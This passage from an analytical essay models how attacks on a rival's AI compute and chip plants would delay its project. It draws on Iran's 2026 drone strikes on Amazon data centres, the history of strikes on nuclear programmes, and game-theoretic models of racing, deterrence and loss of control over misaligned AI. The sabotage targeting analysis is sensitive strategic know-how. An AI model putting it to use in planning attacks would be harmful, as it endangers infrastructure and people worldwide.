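Attacking chip production works differently because it removes the future chips that would have replaced those lost. The table below shows how four kinds of attack would affect the same invented country. Before the attack, the country was two years away from being able to build a system that needs 400 units, and it could already build one that needs 100. If the attacker hits chip production, it stays at a tenth of the planned level throughout. The last column assumes that, even after the attack, better algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, the rate Egan reports.

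| What the attacker destroys | Delay to a system needing 400 units | Delay to a system needing 100 units | Delay to the 100-unit system if algorithms keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing compute | 3½ months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% of chip production | 3 years | None | None |
| Both | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 4 months | 16 months |
| Both, and then 90% of all new chips | 6½ years | 6½ years | 2 years |

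These figures are only illustrative, but the researcher's much more detailed model behaves in much the same way.

### What each kind of attack achieves in the model

Only a few plants can make and package the most advanced chips, and the researcher thinks losing them would probably remove more than 90 per cent of new compute for years. At its most effective, an attack on chip production alone delays a project almost ten times as long as an attack on existing compute alone. But it has to come early, because destroying the plants causes little delay once a developer has installed most of the chips it needs.

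Attacking existing compute and chip production together doesn't increase the longest delay by much, but the effect lasts until later in the project because a developer that has lost its chips depends on new ones.

The longest delays come from sustained attacks, in which the attacker also destroys 90 per cent of new compute every month. Few chips leave the damaged plants, and the attacker destroys most of those after they are installed. Such a campaign would amount to a long war against the developer's industry and make peace much harder to negotiate.

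An attack during the last year before superintelligence delays the project by no more than three years in any of these scenarios. In that year, AI systems are doing much of the research, and algorithms improve so quickly that the project can manage with far fewer chips. An attacker could gain more time by striking earlier, but, as with Iran, it would have less evidence that the rival was close to anything dangerous.

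The researcher conservatively estimates that even the more limited versions of these attacks would have to hit several dozen sites to cause a delay of several years. China would find this harder than the United States would, because it would have more sites to destroy and less ability to reach them. An attack would also damage China's own supply of Nvidia chips, which come from the same plants. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) concluded that the United States would probably keep its lead in AI supercomputers for at least another six years, so the imbalance may last. Yet China has the stronger motive to attack because it is behind.

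The researcher also doubts that the time gained would be worth much. A state might want a delay to negotiate or to work out how to keep AI under control. But the attack would convince the other side that it was fighting for survival, and that side might then move its project into hardened sites under military control and pay less attention to safety. Iran reacted similarly, burying its facilities and shutting out inspectors.

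### Handing the surviving chips to one project

A country at war over AI would probably reassign its remaining chips from commercial uses such as video services and online shops. In the model, the government can respond to an attack by giving 90% of all surviving and future compute to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research.

Suppose the leading company held 20 of the country's 100 units of compute before the attack and used 37 per cent of them, the model's starting figure, to serve customers. That left 12.6 units for research. If an attack destroys 90 units and the government gives the company nine of the remaining ten for research, its research compute falls by less than a third. If the attack destroys only 50 units and the company gets the same share of the rest, it has 45 units for research, more than three times what it had before.

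In the model, this centralisation nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on compute and chip production. If the attack hits only chip production, centralisation can even speed the project up. The researcher's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which might frighten the American government into giving one company more compute than it would have bought for itself.

This is probably the model's most important result and one of its least certain. A government would have to seize property from some of the world's largest companies and cut off services that the rest of the economy relies on. Chips scattered among many sites are also harder to combine for one large training run than chips in a single building. If the attacker had already destroyed the leading company's own data centres, the company would have to rebuild its operations on unfamiliar machines. Centralisation could still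 recover much of the loss if it worked half as well as the model assumes.

### Repairing Amazon's data centres

Iran's attacks on Amazon in 2026 offer some evidence about how data centres withstand war. In early March, drones hit two of the company's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third centre, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but no protection from drones.

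Amazon's forecasts of the repair time kept getting longer. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes an early notice that restoring connections would take "several hours", then another that recovery would take "at least a day". By 3 March the company expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Goel's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (2026) reports that some services could not return until workers had repaired the buildings. At the end of April, Amazon was forecasting several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026).

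In September, more than six months after the attack, Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of its three groups of data centres in the UAE. It was still working on the other two and gave no completion date, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. In Bahrain, where a second site had been damaged in April, Amazon had no way left to recover data that customers had not already moved, and promised its next update for early 2027. Services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE were still down in late October.

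Amazon's customers recovered much sooner than its damaged data centers. Banks and payment services in the region suffered outages at first (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*), but the disruption stayed local. By September most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. An AI developer with spare capacity elsewhere could likewise resume work long before anyone repaired the damaged site, if it had kept copies of its models.

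An AI project could recover faster or slower than Amazon. Amazon was repairing ordinary cloud facilities in a war zone and could send its customers abroad, so it had less reason to hurry than a government racing to build superintelligence would. But Iran hit only a few of Amazon's many sites. A country that had lost most of its data centres would have nowhere to move the work, and its builders would compete for the same transformers, cooling equipment and chips.

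### Whether defenders would keep investing

The model assumes that the defender sticks to its original building plans whatever the attacker does. The researcher acknowledges that investors and insurers might refuse to fund buildings that a rival could bomb, and that the government would then have to pay. If the government didn't pay, the defender would replace its lost compute more slowly and the delay would be longer.

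The attacks have not stopped investment in the Gulf so far. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects had generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs and some delays from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an executive at Oracle, an American cloud company, said the company was adding data centres in both countries but was reluctant to say where they all were.

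There were signs of caution too. Well over a year after the announcement, OpenAI had not signed a lease for its planned one-fifth of a huge data centre complex in the UAE, though the war may not have been the only reason. The UAE was considering spreading the complex across the country and putting some data centres underground. Either change would raise costs and slow construction but make another attack less effective.

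Iran's attacks were small compared with those in the model, and private companies might not keep investing if they expected to lose nine in ten of their buildings. The Gulf evidence therefore supports the assumption of continued investment only for limited attacks.

### What the model leaves out

The estimated delay depends heavily on the forecast of compute growth, because growth makes up the loss. In the earlier example, a country that doubled its compute every year needed 11 months to recover from a 90 per cent loss. At 50 per cent growth a year, it would need 19 months. Shortages of power or chips that slowed growth would lengthen the delay from a single attack, although they would also postpone the dangerous capability even if no attack took place.

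The model covers computing hardware but not the power supply. The Carnegie Endowment found in June 2026 that how long it takes to get power affects a data centre's returns more than energy prices or taxes do, and that projects can stall while they wait for permits and grid connections. Replacement data centres would face the same wait unless the government gave them priority, so including power would probably lengthen the estimated delay.

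The model also leaves out staff. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that war could delay advanced AI by many years, partly because experts might die, flee or be drafted. It also considers damage to power plants, interruptions to world trade and a collapse in demand for chips. The paper doesn't calculate how long each of these harms would last, but it explains how a general war could cause a longer delay than the model's attacks on compute alone. The loss of staff would matter less if AI systems were already doing much of the research.

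Software progress could greatly shorten the delay. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives its author's median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automated AI research. At that average rate, a developer that lost 90 per cent of its compute would make up the tenfold loss in two months. But the guess is for a company going as fast as possible with its compute intact, and losing most of its chips would slow the research needed to make up for them.

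*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a much larger role. It assumes that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is proportional to growth in compute. If an attack on chip production halved the growth rate of compute, the length of those tasks would take twice as long to double. Under this assumption, better algorithms could do little to offset a chip shortage, so an attack on chip production would have a more lasting effect. The paper studies slower spending by OpenAI rather than an attack, and finds longer delays for more demanding milestones.

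A rougher estimate gives a similar result to the model's. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. By that rule, a developer that permanently lost nine-tenths of its compute would fall one to two years behind. A temporary loss should delay it less, which is consistent with the small effect in the model of destroying existing compute alone.

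The disagreement about software matters more than the others because it affects both how long an attack would delay a project and when it would have to happen. If algorithms improve quickly even with few chips, a late attack would achieve little, and a developer could finish its work on hardware that the attacker missed. If progress depends mainly on compute, an attack on chip production could delay a rival by several years, but only if it happened before most of the chips were in place.

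## What the record shows across cases

Estimates of how long an attack would delay an AI project come from models, because no state is known to have tried to stop one by force. States have attacked nuclear facilities just often enough for researchers to look for patterns. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps wrote the two main studies, one about which programmes states attack and the other about whether the attacks work.

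### Which programmes states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Attacks are rare, and Fuhrmann puts the total since 1941 at "more than a dozen". A plan counted as serious if a leader or minister had authorised it, asked another country for help or argued for it in private. The Soviet Union is included because it asked the United States in the 1970s to help it attack a South African plant.

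One statistical analysis found that three factors made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic developer, and opposed foreign policies. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, which had fought it in earlier wars. It did not bomb those in Algeria, which may also have wanted a bomb but had never fought a major war with Israel. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a country that was not a democracy. Alliances may explain this as much as autocracy does, since Britain, France and Australia, three of the democracies that built or considered a bomb, were American allies.

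Fear of retaliation or condemnation had no measurable effect on decisions to attack. That is hard to reconcile with the decisions of 1994, when American leaders had casualty estimates for a Korean war, and of 2007, when Bush worried about bombing Syria without warning. With so few attacks to analyse, a real effect could easily go undetected.

The result for past conflict is firmer. In 2020 other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, according to a replication record for the Fuhrmann and Kreps article. The estimate is nearly three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The rerun also didn't test whether the result holds under a different statistical model.

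Iran is a test case from outside the data. In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, thought an attack was less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. Israel and Iran began attacking each other directly in 2024. That October, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel, according to Axios' *Israel's attack on Iran mires years of Trump and Obama seeking a nuclear deal* (2025). Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites eight months later. This sequence fits the theory, but anyone relying on past conflict as a warning sign would have had little notice.

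### Whether the attacks worked

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. It found evidence that peacetime attacks delayed the target's nuclear programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were.

The Allied campaign against Germany's supply of heavy water, which Germany needed for its planned reactor, shows that an attack can hit its target and still achieve little. A British commando raid on the plant in occupied Norway failed in 1942. Hundreds of bombs dropped in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, doubts that any of this mattered, because scientific errors would probably have kept Germany from building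 a bomb during the war anyway.

Dan Reiter, whose survey also covers chemical and biological weapons, is more pessimistic than Kreps and Fuhrmann. He concludes that limited strikes are generally ineffective, for two reasons. Poor intelligence leads states to attack programmes that weren't close to producing a weapon, such as the alleged chemical weapons plant that the United States hit in Sudan in 1998. And since 1981 developers have expected to be attacked, so they have buried, duplicated and hidden their facilities. In the 1991 Gulf War the coalition made nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's unconventional weapons sites but hit only a small fraction of the nuclear targets.

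Overthrowing the government avoids the need to find every site. Reiter calls the record of such wars mixed, counting Germany, Italy and Japan after 1945 as successes, along with Grenada and Panama, and Haiti and the Dominican Republic among the failures. Most of these wars had nothing to do with stopping a weapons programme, so they show whether an invader can install a lasting democracy but offer little evidence about proliferation. By 2005, Congress had appropriated $207.5 billion for the Iraq war, which was meant to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. In the disorder after the invasion, looters raided dozens of sites and took materials useful for making such weapons.

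Reiter prefers diplomacy, and cites a count of 21 states, not including Libya, that have given up nuclear weapons or the ambition to build them since 1945. That is far more than the number of successful air strikes. However, some of these states had their own reasons for giving up, so the count alone doesn't show how many did so because outsiders persuaded them.

The 2011 Belfer Center brief on attacks on nuclear infrastructure counts only three attacks as "discriminate", meaning aimed at a nuclear programme and not part of a wider bombing campaign: those on the Norwegian plant, Osirak and al-Kibar. The brief expects attacks to discourage beginners and provoke advanced states, whose engineers and officials have a stake in continuing. It says a state partway to making its own fissile material might either give up or continue, since rebuilding is expensive but the attack has given it a reason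 to want a deterrent.

The brief also observed that states had attacked adversaries suspected of starting a nuclear programme, not those close to a bomb. The 2025 attacks on Iran broke that pattern. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that Iran's closeness to a bomb failed to deter attack, and that its security declined as its nuclear capability grew from 2023 to 2025. The attacks are also the first clear test of the brief's warning about advanced programmes, but the result is still uncertain because inspectors have been shut out.

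### What so few cases can prove

The finding that peacetime attacks cause delay rests on Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, the only two peacetime strikes since 1941 that Fuhrmann and Kreps count in their 2012 article. Even if both succeeded, two cases cannot confidently rule out a success rate as low as 22 per cent, because a method with that rate would succeed twice in a row about one time in twenty (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Scholars also still dispute whether the raid on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb at all.

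The wartime attacks are more numerous, but several hit the same Norwegian plant, the same Iranian power station at Bushehr or the same Iraqi programme, so the 14 attacks are closer to a handful of independent cases. Researchers also disagree about how to score them. Fuhrmann treats the American missile strike of January 1993 as a setback for Iraq, while Reiter counts it as an attack on a dormant programme. In a data set this small, moving one case from success to failure can change the conclusion.

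Attackers also choose their targets, which can inflate the recorded success rate. Suppose ten states have weapons programmes, three each at a single exposed site and seven each spread over many hidden ones. A strike has an 80 per cent chance of causing a long delay to an exposed programme and a 20 per cent chance against a scattered one. If attackers strike only the three exposed programmes, the recorded success rate will be about 80 per cent. If they struck all ten, the expected rate would be 38 per cent. The decisions not to bomb China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994 suggest that real attackers do favour easier targets.

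The record on sanctions is biased the other way, as Miller showed, because the states most vulnerable to them tend to give in before anyone imposes them. The record therefore probably makes air strikes look better than they are and sanctions look worse, so their success rates should not be compared directly.

Later events can also end a programme before anyone learns what an attack achieved. Germany lost the war, Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Syria fell into civil war. In each case a researcher has to guess how the programme would have gone without the attack, and then how it would have gone without the later event.

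Both of Fuhrmann and Kreps's studies leave out some methods of pre-emptive action. Georgia Tech describes a separate data set on nuclear scientists, in which at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed people working on nine national programmes. The data show more clearly how often states do this than whether it works.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the main cases in which a state acted. The column on resolve is the least reliable, because it is tempting to judge how much a government wanted a weapon by whether it eventually gave up.

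| Case and instrument | How visible and concentrated | Dependence on outsiders | Resolve | Follow-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981: air strike | Public; one reactor | High, but many possible suppliers | High, though the programme was drifting | Ordinary inspections, which missed the new work | Plutonium route closed; backfire |
| Syria, 2007: air strike | Secret; one reactor | High, on North Korea | Unknown | IAEA questions that Syria would not answer | Apparent abandonment |
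| South Korea, 1975–76: threats and supply denial | One foreign plant, not yet built | High, on France and the United States | Moderate | American protection and scrutiny | Abandonment, completed by 1982 |
| Taiwan, 1976: threats | Few sites | High, on the United States | High | Extra inspections, but the reactor kept running | Delay of a decade at most |
| Taiwan, 1988: threats | Secret plant, exposed by an informant | High, on the United States | Uncertain under a new president | Reactor shut down | Abandonment |
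| Pakistan, 1979–90: sanctions | Known enrichment plant | High for aid; parts from many sellers | Very high | Waivers during the Afghan war | No clear delay; a bomb |
| North Korea, 1994: agreement | One main complex | Moderate | High | Inspectors until 2002 | Eight-year freeze on plutonium, then a bomb |
| Iran, 2009–12: sabotage and killings | Few plants, all inspected | Low | High | More sabotage from 2020 | About three months' delay at most |
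| Iran, 2010–18: sanctions, then agreement | Few plants, all inspected | High for oil sales, low for technology | High, but open to a bargain | Inspections; the United States withdrew in 2018 | Delay, then renewed growth |
| Iran, 2025–26: air strikes | Known plants, buried uranium | Low | High, and probably rising | A second war; no inspectors at the bombed sites | Delay, perhaps of six months to two years; backfire possible |
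| China, since 2022: chip controls | Many companies and data centres | High for advanced chips | High | Rules tightened, loosened and tightened again | Probable delay; some push towards domestic chips |

### The conditions that recur

The three programmes that ended without a war, in South Korea, Taiwan and Syria, all depended on a foreign country for something they could not easily replace. Two ended under pressure from an ally and one after an air strike, so the dependence may matter more than the method used to stop them. Iraq lost the reactor it had bought from France, but it had money and could buy different technology elsewhere, so it is only an apparent exception. Pakistan relied on American aid, but it could buy centrifuge parts all over Europe. A developer is vulnerable when it depends on a supplier it cannot replace, or on a protector that is prepared to leave.

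A programme with a single point of failure is easier to stop in the short run. Fuhrmann and Kreps gave this as the reason Israel could stop both reactors. In 2012 they warned that Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones and could rebuild without foreign help. They were right that bombing would leave Iran with a route to a weapon. They also expected Iran to replace destroyed plants fairly quickly, but more than a year after the first strikes, satellite images showed no clear attempt to rebuild the above-ground centrifuge factories.

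Events after the first action seem to have mattered as much as the action itself. The best evidence comes from comparing the same country at different times, because wealth, enemies and scientific talent vary less within a country over time than between countries. Taiwan resumed its weapons work after 1976, when it still had its reactor, and stopped after 1988, when the reactor was gone. Iraq expanded its nuclear programme after the 1981 raid, when inspectors saw only what it declared. After 1991, under sanctions and much more intrusive inspections, it ended that programme and destroyed its chemical weapons, as Reiter notes. Iran's stock of enriched uranium stayed small while the 2015 agreement held and grew after it broke down.

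These comparisons may exaggerate what inspectors achieve. A government that has decided to resume work will expel them, so their departure can result from the decision to build. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, after the oil shipments stopped. In Iraq, defeat in the 1991 war may have changed Saddam's calculations more than inspections did.

Syria fits least well with theories that stress follow-up. It accepted no meaningful inspections after the raid, yet apparently never tried to build another reactor. Poverty, exposure and the loss of a discreet supplier are plausible reasons, but nobody used them to predict this outcome.

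Another difficulty is timing. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when they are hardest to justify under international law. Supply denial and diplomatic pressure are easier to justify early, because a government needs less evidence to refuse a sale or a loan than to bomb a facility.

### What carries over to AI developers

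Of the patterns in these cases, dependence on foreign suppliers applies best to AI, at least for China. Chinese AI companies still rely on foreign chips, memory and chipmaking machines, much as South Korea's nuclear weapons program relied on a reprocessing plant from France. The United States has no comparable supplier that China could cut off, although its chips come from factories in Taiwan that China could blockade or bomb. Even for China the comparison is imperfect, because export controls target a whole industry rather than a single project that could be cancelled, as South Korea's was.

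Private ownership changes who has to be persuaded. Park or Saddam could end a weapons programme with an order. An AI company's managers answer to investors and customers, so outsiders can put pressure on them through revenue, insurance or access to foreign markets without convincing a head of state. However, if one company stops, its researchers can move to a competitor and continue their work there. An attack might also prompt the government to intervene, and it could give the surviving chips to one company.

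A state that abandons a nuclear weapon gives up a military asset but also saves money. AI developers sell the models they are building, and hospitals, banks and armies use the same chips and methods. Paying for restraint in AI would therefore cost far more. The United States spent about $400 million on the eight-year freeze in North Korea, while large AI projects in the Gulf alone are worth more than $100 billion. Commercial value also makes resolve harder to judge, since a company may race ahead for profit without wanting a dangerous capability, and a rival government may not be able to tell the difference.

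Knowledge spreads more easily in AI than in weapons design. A. Q. Khan had to ship centrifuge parts as well as drawings, and his customers then needed years to make the machines work. Anyone with enough chips can run an open model the day it is released. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran shipped enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could weigh what was left. Inspectors can't confirm in the same way that a developer has given up a trained model, because it may have kept a copy.

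In the model of attacks on computing capacity, a growing country soon makes up for lost data centres but not for lost chip plants. Those plants are AI's closest equivalent to the single reactor at Osirak. Unlike that reactor, they supply the whole world, including the attacker, so the most effective target technically is also one of the most harmful to hit.

By the 2010 study's criteria, American leaders should be fairly likely to consider attacking Chinese AI projects, because China is an autocracy, its foreign policy diverges from America's, and the two countries' troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Proposals such as MAIM usually involve China sabotaging American projects instead, and the study's data include no strike on a democracy without nuclear weapons. The study is weak evidence about either case, because it covered targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

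The hardest difference to work around is that nobody has agreed how to measure an AI developer's distance from the threshold. Analysts could debate how many months a country was from a nuclear weapon because they agreed to measure kilograms of uranium, enrichment levels and numbers of centrifuges. Negotiators could also use these measures to write limits that Iran could meet. Computing power is a poor substitute for them in AI because algorithms keep improving, which reduces the computing power needed to reach a given capability. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project might not know beforehand whether the project was dangerous, or afterwards whether the sabotage had delayed it by a month or two years.

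## Early action compared with deterrence after the threshold

If a government cannot judge a rival's progress well enough to sabotage the project in time, it can let the rival finish and then deter it from using what it has built, as the United States did when China and North Korea developed nuclear weapons. Deterrence has not failed in those cases, partly because of features peculiar to nuclear weapons, some of which advanced AI may lack. The leading state can also try to convince its rivals that it will not exploit its advantage.

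### Why states can deter a nuclear rival

A state can deter a nuclear attack if it could retaliate after absorbing one, which is called a second-strike capability. An attacker has little to gain from striking first if it expects even a few warheads to reach its own cities, so the number of weapons that would survive an attack matters more than the number a state owns. For example, 20 missiles on submarines might all survive a first strike that could destroy 1,000 missiles at two bases.

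In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem explains why states are tempted to act early, describes what changes once a state has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army to be able to destroy its cities, but a nuclear state can destroy them without winning a battle. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may prevail.

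Nuclear deterrence also benefits because everyone can see a nuclear explosion and usually tell who caused it. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection, notes that no state could bomb American AI sites anonymously, whereas the source of a cyberattack or sabotage might stay hidden. Threatening retaliation does little to restrain an attacker that expects to escape blame. Mueller adds that nuclear threats can also work when the target doubts them, because even a small chance of catastrophe is hard to ignore.

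### The debate between Waltz and Sagan

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagree about how far to trust this logic as more states acquire the bomb. Waltz and Sagan, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, set out the two positions. Waltz thinks "more may be better", because nuclear weapons make war too costly to start. He argues that even poor states can easily build small forces that would survive an attack, and that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one", as quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*

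In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest, Waltz cites the Cuban missile crisis and China's behaviour abroad during the Cultural Revolution as examples of nuclear caution. The Chinese example is weaker than he suggests, because China ambushed Soviet border guards in 1969, during that period.

Sagan expects more nuclear states to mean more chances of an accident, a miscalculation or a bad decision by a military organisation following its own habits. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls his debate with Waltz an unfair fight, because a single failure of deterrence would be enough to prove Waltz wrong.

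A calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose each pair of nuclear rivals has a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. Two such pairs would have about a 61 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without one, but ten pairs would have about an 8 per cent chance. If the yearly risk were 0.01 per cent, ten pairs would have about a 95 per cent chance. Nobody can measure the yearly risk well enough to settle the disagreement. Sagan's advantage in the debate also doesn't establish that force is the better choice, because a single failed preventive war could also be disastrous.

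### How a failed strike affects later deterrence

A state that attacks early and fails may still have to deter its rival later. The National Interest's *After Prevention* (2011) argued that bombing Iran would make this harder in four ways. Iran would disperse and hide its facilities, and might build more weapons so that some would survive another attack. It would be less cautious about giving nuclear material to groups such as Hezbollah. Arab governments would find it politically harder to join an American alliance against it. And in a war, Iran would have less reason to believe it could avoid destruction by holding back its nuclear weapons.

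Since June 2025, Iran has fortified its sites and kept inspectors away from its uranium, which supports the first prediction. The prediction about Arab governments looks weaker, because Iran gave American allies in the Gulf their own reason to oppose it by firing missiles at them. The other two predictions are hard to test while Iran has no known bomb.

Deterrence needs a threat, but also a promise not to attack a state that holds back, because a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Bombing Iran may have made American threats more believable, but Israel and the United States attacked Iran twice during negotiations, which makes their promises less believable.

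The test at the start treated H, the harm from a rival that crosses the threshold, as fixed. If an attack makes a surviving rival harder to deter, it also raises H. In the original example, acting cut the expected harm from 60 to 45. If acting also raised H from 100 to 130, the expected harm would fall only to 58.5, reducing the benefit from 15 to 1.5.

### When a first strike pays

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a formula for how retaliation deters a first strike, and argues that the same logic fails for advanced AI. In his nuclear case, a state that strikes first has a chance π of disarming its rival and winning a prize worth V. If the strike fails, the state suffers damage D from retaliation. It pays the cost of acting, I, either way. Waiting keeps the peace and is worth zero, so striking pays only if

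V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Suppose that I is 10 and D is 1,000. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance of disarming its rival would need a prize greater than (10 + 900) ÷ 0.1, or 9,100. With a 50 per cent chance, it would need a prize greater than (10 + 500) ÷ 0.5, or 1,020, which is still more than the damage it risked. Doubling D would almost double the prize required, so the prospect of severe retaliation restrains both sides.

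In Tan's AI case, the first move is to deploy artificial general intelligence, not to attack anyone. The symbol π now means the chance that the AI is aligned, and D is the damage to each side if it is not. The state that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. Its rival gets nothing if the AI is aligned and suffers the same disaster if it isn't, so the rival expects −(1 − π)D. The damage appears in both payoffs and cancels out, which leaves deploying better than letting the rival deploy whenever

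V > I ÷ π

With the same numbers, the prizes required are these:

| π | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to prefer deploying AI to following | Prize needed for deploying AI to have a positive expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 100 | 9,100 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 20 | 1,020 |
| 0.9 | 122 | 11 | 122 |

If alignment has a 50% chance of success and the prize is worth between 20 and 1,020, a state will deploy AI even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Increasing the severity of the disaster widens the region but does not make states more careful.

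Fear of disaster can even hasten deployment if each developer thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes its AI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's AI has a 49 per cent chance. Under Tan's formula for unequal safety, the prize required to justify deployment falls from 20 to zero, so the state would deploy just to keep its rival from doing so.

These results depend on the pessimistic assumption that if a state waits in the AI case, its rival deploys anyway, with the same risk of disaster, whereas a state that waits in the nuclear case gets peace. If both states could wait in the AI case, the damage would no longer cancel out, and each would have the same reason for caution as in the nuclear case. Tan answers that the race has already begun, so a state must expect its rival to continue.

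Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which each state chooses between racing and pausing. They assume that racing gives a state a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning, pausing is in each state's own interest. If the loss would be less severe, both states may prefer a joint pause, but each may fear that the other will cheat. When the two are nearly level and value winning highly enough, they race.

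The models differ mainly in whether one state's restraint reduces the danger. Tan assumes that it doesn't, because someone else will deploy an equally risky system. Roussel and colleagues allow a state to make its own AI safer by pausing. Tan's assumption looks too strong for the American and Chinese projects because they are so far ahead of most others, but it would become more realistic if many developers were close to the threshold.

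### Whether the loser could retaliate

Tan also assumes that the winner of the race dominates the loser completely and that the loser cannot strike back. Suppose instead that the loser in his example keeps its nuclear weapons, and that trying to dominate it carries a one-in-ten chance of retaliation that lowers the winner's payoff by 1,000. The expected value of winning then falls by 100. With an even chance of alignment, the prize needed for a state to prefer deploying rises from 20 to 120. Unlike damage from misaligned AI, this loss doesn't cancel out, because the state can avoid it by not trying to dominate its rival.

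Fearon's chapter argues that the loser's arsenal would probably survive. To escape retaliation, the winner would need either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time, using a plan that nobody could test in advance. If AI could destroy each of 100 launchers with 99 per cent reliability, and the failures were independent, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 37 per cent. The defender could use decoys to reduce that chance further.

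The failures might not be independent, since one cyberattack on a command system could disable many weapons together. Fearon proposes keeping such systems off outside networks and using codes on paper. Against a much better missile defence, a state could deliver bombs in other ways, such as by underwater drone or by smuggling them into the enemy's country. A bomb hidden in a foreign city would restore deterrence, but it would make an accident or a theft much more frightening.

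Leads in AI may also be too short to exploit. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach important milestones close together. They add that a state with a lead would be unsure how big it was or how long it would last. The gap of a few months between released American and Chinese models fits this view, though it would be a poor guide to future leads if AI systems began improving themselves.

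Turning AI into military power also takes time. An AI might design an excellent swarm of drones, but a country would still have to build factories, make the drones and train its forces to use them. Fearon thinks the largest military gains may go to countries that use AI to make their defence industries more efficient, which is partly a political problem. The delay gives rivals time to respond, although it would be much shorter for a software-only attack.

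Together, these points make it unlikely that a country such as China would be helpless against an American superintelligence, or the United States against a Chinese one. They are much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence also protects vital interests better than minor ones, and Fearon accepts that AI might help a state seize territory that its opponent cared less about.

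A rival with advanced AI might also avoid any single act that would justify retaliation. It could spread propaganda, break into computers or gradually dominate important industries. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but the same threat is hard to believe over a series of small intrusions by an attacker the government cannot identify.

Leaders may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if Fearon is right that one would fail. Mueller stresses that decisions depend on what leaders believe about AI, so he advises the leading country not to exaggerate AI's military potential. American AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate it, because bold claims attract investment.

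### If the danger is loss of control

Deterrence works on people who can choose whether to do harm. A developer that loses control of its AI has not chosen the result and may already be suffering the worst consequences, so threatening to punish it adds little. Fearon's reassuring argument doesn't settle this problem, because he says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own.

A state could instead threaten the developer before deployment. In Tan's model, a penalty that falls only on the deploying state does not cancel out, so it raises the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile. If alignment has an even chance of success, a penalty of 100 for misaligned AI raises that prize from 20 to 120. The penalty would have to be 2,000, twice the damage to each side, to make the state take full account of the harm to both, and Tan acknowledges that nobody could bear a penalty of twice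 the damage from global ruin.

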